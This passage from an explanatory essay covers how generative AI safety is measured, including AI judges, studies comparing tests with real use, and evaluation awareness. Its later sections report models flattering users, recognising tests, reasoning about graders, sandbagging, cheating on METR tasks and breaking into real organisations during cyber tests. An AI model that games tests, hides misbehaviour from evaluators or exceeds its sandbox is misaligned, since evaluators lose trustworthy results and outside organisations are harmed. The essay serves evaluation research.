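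Listing hazards for an open-ended system is also slow. Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, a presentation for the US Department of Defense, report that even experts found it very difficult to start from scratch. The systems they studied retrieve documents and use a language model to answer questions from them, much as the hospital's assistant does with discharge summaries. Charnetzki and Pomales used STPA to prepare six general scenarios that each team can adapt, such as "the user relies on the system too much or too little", and matched each one with suitable tests. In a fictional example about business intelligence, the highest priority was poor output that nobody detects. Ready-made scenarios save time, but they are likely to miss a hazard specific to one service, such as a nurse line that closes at ten.

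### AI judges as measuring instruments

Evaluators can score school arithmetic with an answer key, but a hundred differently worded replies to a patient could all be acceptable. Reading such replies takes a long time, so evaluators often have another language model score them. This AI judge is a measuring instrument, and evaluators can estimate its errors by comparing its scores with people's.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80, which means that it flags 80% of harmful answers, and a specificity of 0.97, which means that it passes 97% of harmless ones. It flags 4% of the assistant's answers. Some of these are harmful answers that it caught, and others are harmless answers that it flagged by mistake. If θ is the true share of harmful answers, then

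0.04 = 0.80θ + 0.03(1 − θ)

Solving this gives θ = 0.01/0.77, or about 1.3%. For any judge with sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀ that flags a share p of the answers, the formula is

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The table shows what it implies for 10,000 answers.

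| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 104 | 26 | 130 |
| Harmless | 296 | 9,574 | 9,870 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

A hospital that reported the judge's 4% as its rate of harmful answers would overstate that rate threefold. About three quarters of the flags are false alarms, because harmless answers far outnumber harmful ones. The correction estimates how many answers are harmful but doesn't identify them. A nurse would still have to read the 400 flagged answers to find the 104 harmful ones, and would miss the other 26 harmful answers, which the judge didn't flag.

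### When the correction fails

When harm is rare, a small error in the judge's assumed specificity greatly changes the estimated rate of harm. If the specificity were really 0.96, false alarms alone would account for the 4% and the estimated rate would be zero. If it were 0.98, the estimated rate would be 2.6%. To know the specificity to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 1,100 harmless answers.

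The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor. The denominator in the formula, q₁ + q₀ − 1, is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags answers at random. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimate by 1.3 points when J is 0.77, but by 10 points when J is 0.1.

Evaluators face another problem when they estimate a judge's errors once and use the same correction for several models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this by having AI judges mark answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma was slightly more accurate on biology questions, but one judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

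| Method | Gemma's lead in biology, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | |
| Judge without correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a separate correction for each | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate for each | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the comparison worse than no correction, and its interval did not reveal the problem. Fiedler recommends comparing J for the two models first, which would have given a clear warning here. This check is less helpful for close comparisons. On mathematics questions, the difference in J could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

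Prediction-powered inference, in the last row, starts with an estimate from human labels and uses the judge only to adjust it. For example, a nurse reads 500 of the assistant's answers and finds that 8, or 1.6%, are harmful. The judge flagged 5% of those 500 answers but 4% of all answers, so the nurse's sample was probably a little worse than average. The method lowers the nurse's figure by a fraction of that one-point gap. With sensitivity and specificity as above, the best fraction is about a quarter, which gives an estimate of about 1.3%. With a useless judge, the fraction would be close to zero and the hospital would use the nurse's figure. This makes the method safer, but it generally requires new human labels for every model.

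Researchers often show that an LLM judge agrees well with people, then run significance tests on its raw scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that this produces too many false positives. With many measures of agreement for numerical scores, the risk was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a very consistent judge has little random error, so a small constant bias stands out and looks like a real difference. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worth using, with a correction, if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2.

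No correction can make up for a bad definition of harm. A judge calibrated to the hospital's definition A, which counts only dangerous instructions, could be perfectly accurate by that definition and still count no missed referrals. People may also disagree when they apply the same definition, in which case the judge's sensitivity depends on whose labels the evaluator uses.

### Restricting a system to a stated domain

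Makers of automated vehicles limit open-endedness by stating the conditions in which a car's automation should work, such as motorways in dry weather, and testing it in those conditions. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes the same approach for general models that handle images as well as text. It argues that these models have so many applications that their risks are otherwise "intractable" to evaluate, and calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

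A domain needs a means of enforcement. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether an AI agent is still within certified conditions. If it isn't, all later safety guarantees lapse and a planned fallback begins, such as handing control to a person. The conditions can include rules as well as physical limits. For example, a robot might be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at hours when the hospital forbids it.

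The image analyses support the case for restriction. Failures and hazards for an artist's use could be defined only after a filmmaker or a particular storyboard had been chosen. But choosing a use for the analysis doesn't restrict the system to that use.

*OffTopicEval* (2025) tests whether language models refuse questions outside an assigned job, in several languages and fields. All the models it covered fell far short, which gives reason to doubt that instructions alone will keep a model to its job. Two simple additions to the prompt, one based on the user's question and one on the model's original instructions, substantially improved refusals without retraining. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would be unwise to assume so without testing them.

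Separate software could block off-topic messages more consistently, but the edge of a subject is much harder to detect than the edge of a motorway. Suppose a patient asks the hospital's assistant about a parking permit and mentions that his wound has started to smell. A strict filter would reject the message as off-topic, and no clinician would find out about the wound. Evaluators would therefore have to measure how often the system refuses questions within its domain as well as how often it answers questions outside it. They would still need to sample messages, because limiting the subjects people can raise does not limit how they phrase their messages.

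### Predicting performance from general abilities

A stated domain helps little when a developer's customers all use its model differently. The developer can instead measure abilities that many tasks share. Kearns argues that users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it scores on one mathematics benchmark, because that ability determines whether it can file their taxes or price their insurance. Individual benchmarks have faults, but combining many of them should give a better estimate of the underlying ability.

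Averaging benchmarks works for faults that are independent of one another. If most benchmarks consist of short, tidy questions, the average of a hundred will be just as misleading about performance on long, untidy questions as a single benchmark.

There is still little evidence that general abilities predict performance on new tasks. Kearns's structured model, which combines latent factors with the effect of model size, predicted unseen scores slightly better than an existing method, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The unseen tests were also other parts of the same benchmark, so they were probably much more like the original tests than a patient's question would be. Kearns also cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, greatly altered models' scores, even though a general ability to do arithmetic shouldn't depend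 on the names. Similarly, in the 2022 tests, Codex often solved common exercises but struggled with unusual ones, although that model is now very old.

A direct comparison could show whether general ability scores or job-specific tests better predict a model's rate of serious errors. Researchers might choose 40 narrow jobs that no benchmark covers, such as answering questions about discharge summaries or checking leases, and try ten models on each. One team would predict every model's rate of serious errors from its general ability scores, and another from 100 test questions written for each job. Experts would then mark a large new sample of answers to check both sets of predictions.

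The general predictions would have to identify the jobs on which a strong model does unexpectedly badly, because showing that stronger models usually make fewer mistakes would not be enough. If they did this about as well as the job-specific tests, developers could reasonably vouch for uses that nobody had tested, and stated domains would be much less necessary. Otherwise, each use would need its own tests. Without evidence that the general predictions work this well, a hospital should trust 1,000 carefully marked answers to its own patients' messages more than any general score.

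## Whether tests before release predict what happens in use

Even 1,000 carefully marked answers show only what the hospital's assistant wrote, but the hospital wants to know what happens to the patients who read them. A measurement scientist would call this a question of external validity. Evaluators can improve external validity by using real messages, recruiting real users and following them for longer. NIST's generalised accuracy addresses only a small part of the question, because it extends a score to similar questions but not to how people use the answers.

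System safety engineers expect test results to differ from what happens in use, however realistic the test questions are. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, share this view and treat a capability test only as an early warning of harm. The technical setup around a model can also have unpredictable effects. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same scaffold raised one model to the top score on one measure and made no difference to another model.

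More realistic tests should track results in use more closely if the measurement scientists are right, but the engineers' view implies that tests should keep failing to predict those results if they leave out the users and the surrounding service. A few studies have directly compared test results with results in use.

### Members of the public with a medical problem

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in Britain to respond to medical scenarios as if they were at home. In one scenario, a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

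The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later had another language model play the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
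|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. For example, if 33% of the people with a model named one, about 46% of the control group would have.

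Users did not always give the models all the relevant information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, although they nearly always named one when given the whole scenario. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later.

People also had trouble picking out the right suggestions from the models' replies. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and people's final lists were only 39% correct. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

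Neither of the tests without human users predicted these results. The researchers picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. Models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about a scenario in which fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. Simulated patients were more realistic, but how often they named a relevant condition in a scenario had no relationship to how often people did. They also varied too little, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

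These results support the engineers' view that evaluations must include the user. But a developer could run a trial with 1,298 people before release, so a measurement scientist could fairly reply that developers need better tests. The trial was also limited because none of the participants were ill, the models date from 2024, and the researchers added the runs without people after registering their plan. In those runs, the models had an easier task because they received every relevant detail in writing. A newer model that asks better questions might lose less information, but this would need to be tested with people.

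### Novices in a laboratory

Language models have outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, which has raised fears that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading language models without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone.

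Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for far more successes, and with so few, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

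Other results suggest that the models helped a little. People with models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference could have been due to chance. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is better evidence about forecasts than about the size of the effect. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with models would complete the core tasks. Four of the 77 did, which gives an interval of roughly 2% to 13%, so the prediction was clearly too high. The forecasters also overestimated how many people without models would succeed, which suggests that they misjudged the difficulty of laboratory work as well as the value of the models.

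Participants had trouble getting accurate answers from the models, which often produced wrong genetic sequences. Those who used the models more were not noticeably more successful, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A written benchmark question leaves out much of this difficulty because an expert has already worked out what to ask.

None of this shows that models released since then are safe. GPT-5 became available to participants only on 7 August, about two weeks before the study ended, and later models are much more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, because better tools or more skilled users could get more out of the same models.

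### Code that passes its tests

Software is easier to study, because the maintainers of an open-source project routinely decide whether to accept a change. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects and passed the automatic tests in 38% of its attempts. The researchers read 15 of its changes and judged none ready to accept. Even the four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average, usually on missing tests, documentation and formatting.

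A sample of four changes is tiny. Even if half of all passing changes were acceptable, four in a row would be unacceptable about 6% of the time. A larger follow-up in March 2026 suggests that about half are acceptable. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five models and 47 human changes that the projects had previously accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human changes. After an adjustment for this inconsistency with past decisions, they would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

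A measurement scientist would describe this as poor content validity. The tests check whether the code works, but a maintainer also cares whether other people can read and maintain it. Scoring readability and maintainability too would narrow the gap. An engineer would notice that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer gets comments and revises the work. Without that feedback, the agents may have looked less useful than they would be in practice. OpenAI points out that tests can also reject correct code, because developers wrote them to check one particular solution.

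### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a model update did well on the company's usual tests and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it. The company released the update because of the users' reactions, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

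A measurement scientist would say that OpenAI's release tests were missing a construct, sycophancy, which the company had discussed but had not turned into a measure for release decisions. The trial with users measured approval, and people often approve of flattery, so a more sycophantic model could easily score higher. On this view, OpenAI should have defined sycophancy and compared the old and new versions, for example by counting how often each praised an obviously bad plan. The company could then have weighed any large increase against the users' approval.

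A safety engineer would look at the feedback and the decision to release the update. Testers had doubts but couldn't stop the release, much as engineers with doubts couldn't stop the Challenger launch. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it used similar ratings as one measure in its trials with users. A model that had learned to please raters would probably do well on that measure, so the trial was not an independent check. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI suspected that the combination caused the problem. On this reading, the company should have held the update until someone had investigated the testers' doubts, and it should have looked for evidence that didn't depend on whether users liked the answers.

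A sycophancy test would probably have caught this failure, but it would miss other failures that nobody had thought to measure. Giving testers a veto would cover more kinds of failure, but it would sometimes block a good update because of a vague feeling. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and also committed to blocking a release on qualitative evidence even when the numbers look good. The decision to release seems to explain more of this case than the missing test does, because OpenAI had a warning and overruled it, though a bad test score would have been harder to overrule. All of this relies on OpenAI's own account, published within a week of the rollback.

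### Harms that build up over long use

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to a focus on short-term feedback that didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone might enjoy flattering answers at first but make worse decisions after six months of them. Weidinger and colleagues expect long-term social interaction with AI to create risks that develop in unexpected ways, and in 2025 they called for longer studies than any published by then.

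The hospital's assistant could cause a gradual harm of this sort. Suppose a patient with a long-term illness has a 90% chance of calling a nurse about a new symptom, and each reassuring conversation with the assistant lowers that chance by 2% of its current value. The chance falls to 88% after one conversation and to 49% after 30 (0.9 × 0.98³⁰). A nurse who read any one of the conversations might find nothing wrong with it.

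A short trial would probably miss this too. Researchers would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 90% to 88%. A longer study, following patients for 30 conversations, would need only about 20 in each group.

Studies that follow users over time provide some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week trial in which 981 people used a chatbot. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have used it more.

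Opinions can also change during a study. In the laboratory trial, people with models were less convinced in the eighth week than in the second that the models were helping them, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. A two-week trial would have recorded a more favourable opinion from model users.

### Tests that did predict use

The best evidence that tests can predict how a model behaves in use comes from an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had a newer model write the next reply. An AI judge then counted how many replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The same judge later did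 this for real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this high correlation probably reflects lasting differences in how common each kind of misbehaviour is. If one kind is a hundred times as common as another in one model, it will usually be more common in the next model too.

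A simple forecast that nothing will change is harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation did better in 8 of those, though a developer can't know before release which categories will change that much. The simulation clearly beat OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests.

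Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model pointlessly uses its search tool as a calculator. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Because the conversations now matched the model, the remaining error had to come from differences between the simulated and real surroundings, such as the tools. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

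Both fields can cite this result to support their approach. A measurement scientist would say that the test was faulty and that more engineering could fix it, while a safety engineer would point out that the biggest errors came from the model's surroundings.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for such old data. But in the six categories most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others.

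These forecasts predict what a model will write, but not how the text affects the reader. The same AI judge scored both the simulated and the real replies, so if it missed some kind of harm, the two rates could agree and both be wrong. OpenAI left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files.

### Paired data that would settle the question

OpenAI's study has real users but no outcomes, and the medical trial has outcomes but no real patients. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need tests and outcomes for the same service. They might recruit 30 hospitals that use the same assistant, and have each hospital use two versions of the model for three months each, in random order. Before the start, three teams would forecast the share of patients with warning signs who speak to a clinician within an hour:

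- The answer team would have experts' marks for each version's replies to a random sample of real messages.
- The patient team would have the same marks and the results of a short trial in which patients used the assistant.
- The service team would have all of this and a diagram of each hospital's service, including the nurse line's hours and who follows up missed calls.

Afterwards, nurses would phone a random sample of all discharged patients, including those who never used the assistant, instead of relying on incident reports. The researchers would also compare each forecast with the hospital's rate before the study, since OpenAI's results show that a forecast of no change can be hard to beat. Following some patients for a year would help reveal harms that build up slowly.

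The two versions might refer 98% and 95% of patients correctly in tests, while the share of patients who reach a clinician ranges from 60% to 90% among hospitals using the same version. Better marking of the answers couldn't explain that spread. If the patient team's forecasts were nearly as accurate as the service team's, measurement scientists could reasonably say that the tests had only needed to include people. If only the service team's forecasts were close, a hospital would have to check its whole service before changing the model or the nurse line's hours, even if the model had done well in the developer's tests.

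## What happens when the tested system reacts to the test

Generative AI models can often recognise a test. Some have found the answers to one, or have left the test environment and broken into other organisations' computers. Yet most comparisons between test results and results in use, including the proposed trial in 30 hospitals, assume that testing a model doesn't change its behaviour, much as measuring a steel rod doesn't change its length.

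Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists clues that include inconsistent replies from software tools, made-up data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. More capable models notice more of these clues, so a test realistic enough for one generation may not be for the next.

### How evaluators detect evaluation awareness

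Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can search this text for remarks about a test. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a judge model scores the text from 1 to 7, where 5 means the tested model recognised the test with reasonable confidence. This method is easy, but it misses a model that recognises a test without writing that down.

Evaluators can also show a model records of conversations and ask it directly which come from tests and which from real use. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen record of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which the best scores among nine leading models were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents at work. Scores depend on how the question is worded, and one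 fixed set of questions understated awareness by up to 0.08, so *EvalDetectBench* selects questions separately for each model. Its scores measure how well a model can identify tests when asked, but not how often it considers unprompted whether it is being tested.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can compare its activity when it reads tests with its activity when it reads real messages. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a difference in every model it examined, at least in some layers. Part of such a difference could come from the format of the tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues against treating evaluation awareness as a single ability, and a model could well score high on one measure of it and low on another.

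### The rise from 2% to 20.6%

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from secretly pursuing their own goals. They also examined an experimental version of OpenAI's o3 during training that rewarded it for solving hard problems, before it had received any safety training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, the share of samples in which its reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability.

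OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined the same training more closely. "Metagaming" is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor a task, whether or not the model has concluded that it is being tested. It also became more common on tests of ability. It was hard to count because the model used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably, and it increasingly referred to whoever might be checking its work with words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", which a search for "test" would have missed.

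One scenario tests whether a model falsifies records to avoid a penalty. Between the late stage of this training and the released version of o3, metagaming in the scenario fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

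Evaluators have since found high awareness of being tested in models from several companies. In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's text so often mentioned a test, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In May, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness Apollo had observed, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognize tests.

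*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the newest figures, which come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These numbers aren't comparable with the 20.6% for o3, which came from written reasoning. cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little or no idea of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

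The more often the model is aware of the test, the more the audit could understate misbehaviour. Suppose the audit found misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts, and awareness prevented all misbehaviour in the 43% of transcripts where the model was aware of the test. The rate in the other 57% would be 0.02/0.57, or 3.5%, which is worse than 2% but a similar order of risk. If the model had been aware in 95% of transcripts, the same 2% overall would mean a rate of 40% in the rest. Both figures assume that the judge caught every case of awareness and that the remaining transcripts are otherwise typical.

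### Whether awareness makes models look safer

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested at OpenAI whether agents respect warnings that they come across during a task. They compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, the company's programming tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, which is the opposite of the usual fear that models behave better when they recognise a test. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

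The likely explanation is that many agents misjudged the purpose of the test. Agents succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when their reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they concluded that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the instructions. Telling agents only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison with real use, where the matching was approximate.

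peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, got a result closer to the usual fear. A sentence telling Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour" cut its rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The two findings may not conflict, because the added sentence hinted at the purpose of the test as well as its existence.

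Evaluators can't apply one correction to a test that makes some models look safer and others more dangerous, as they could with a scale that always reads 2% high. The test may still be useful for ranking models. In OpenAI's study, models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in use.

### METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

Models can also exploit a test's weaknesses. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and found the answers. In June 2026, METR encountered this problem on a larger scale when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using the time horizon, its measure of task length in human working time.

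METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's result depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. The table's middle column shows the effect on an invented task with ten attempts, of which two succeeded honestly, four failed honestly and four involved cheating.

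| Treatment of cheating | Success rate on the invented task | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 2 of 10, or 20% | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Discard the attempt | 2 of 6, or 33% | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | 6 of 10, or 60% | over 270 hours |

Each row measures something different. METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, estimates how long a task the model will complete within the rules, which is what someone who needs usable work would want to know. But a model that cheated might have succeeded honestly if it had tried, so 11.3 hours could understate its ability. Counting cheating as success estimates how long a task the model can pass by any means. That estimate applies outside the test only if there are similar weaknesses to exploit there.

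Discarding the attempts in which the system cheated would be neutral only if cheating were unrelated to the difficulty of the task. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval has an upper bound of 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

METR considered none of the three numbers robust. The highest is far beyond the range METR's tasks can reliably measure, the middle one rests on too little data, and the lowest depends on METR's detection of cheating and its choice to count cheating as failure. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t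 measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

More attempts would narrow the intervals, but METR would still have to choose which row to use. That is a decision about the construct, like the hospital's choice between its two definitions of harm, and it affects work well beyond METR. When Costa assembled a record of AI progress for use in forecasting, 52 of its 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme.

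METR found the openness of the cheating reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect and report this misbehaviour, it would probably detect worse tendencies too. METR would be more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This warning is reasonable, and it means a clean test result can't count for much by itself. METR says telling a well-behaved model from an evasive one requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which pre-release testing hasn't traditionally included.

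### Tests that reached real organisations

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an OpenAI test of cyber security skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

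At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute found related behaviour in a full simulation, which put no outside organisation at risk. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

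A test of this kind can be more dangerous than ordinary use, because evaluators who want to see a model's full abilities remove its safeguards and give it powerful tools. A test is therefore an operation that needs its own hazard analysis. The loss might be damage to an outside organisation, and the hazard would be that an agent under test can act on a system whose owner hasn't agreed to take part. Working through STPA from there would probably produce constraints such as these:

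- Before a run, someone who didn't build the test checks which real systems the agents can reach.
- Monitoring covers what agents send to one another as well as what they send outside.
- A named person on duty can stop every run at once.
- An outside organisation that notices an attack can reach that person immediately.

The Hugging Face case shows why the last of these matters, since the victim disclosed the attack before the tester had traced it. An agent could also cause an accident by mistaking a real situation for an evaluation and treating a real company's computers as part of an exercise. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, agents' reasoning stated that they were in an evaluation in 4.6% to 23.5% of real situations, depending on the model.

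Containment also conflicts with realism. A sealed environment full of invented companies protects outsiders but gives the model more clues that it is being tested. The illustrative hospital faces a version of this problem when it tests its discharge assistant with invented patients. If an invented patient reports chest pain, the on-call doctor may spend ten minutes trying to call them while a real patient waits. The hospital would have to label the test cases in a way that the doctor can see but the assistant can't.

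### Whether AI needs a new kind of safety

Some researchers think that goal-directed systems break the assumptions of both measurement science and safety engineering. If a model adjusts its answers to what it infers the test is about, averaging a thousand attempts doesn't remove the error. An agent may search for gaps in the controls around it, which a physical hazard such as corrosion doesn't do. It may also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report warns that a model could do this to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

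Kroll and colleagues argue that none of this calls for a new kind of safety, and that people wrongly assume AI is so alien that traditional safety concepts "must be reinvented from scratch". They write that unexpected behaviour in a complex, poorly understood system is "just a specific kind of surprise". Both disciplines also have ways to handle a system that reacts. Psychologists add questions to personality tests to catch people who are faking, and Mylius has shown that STPA can include a hostile agent.

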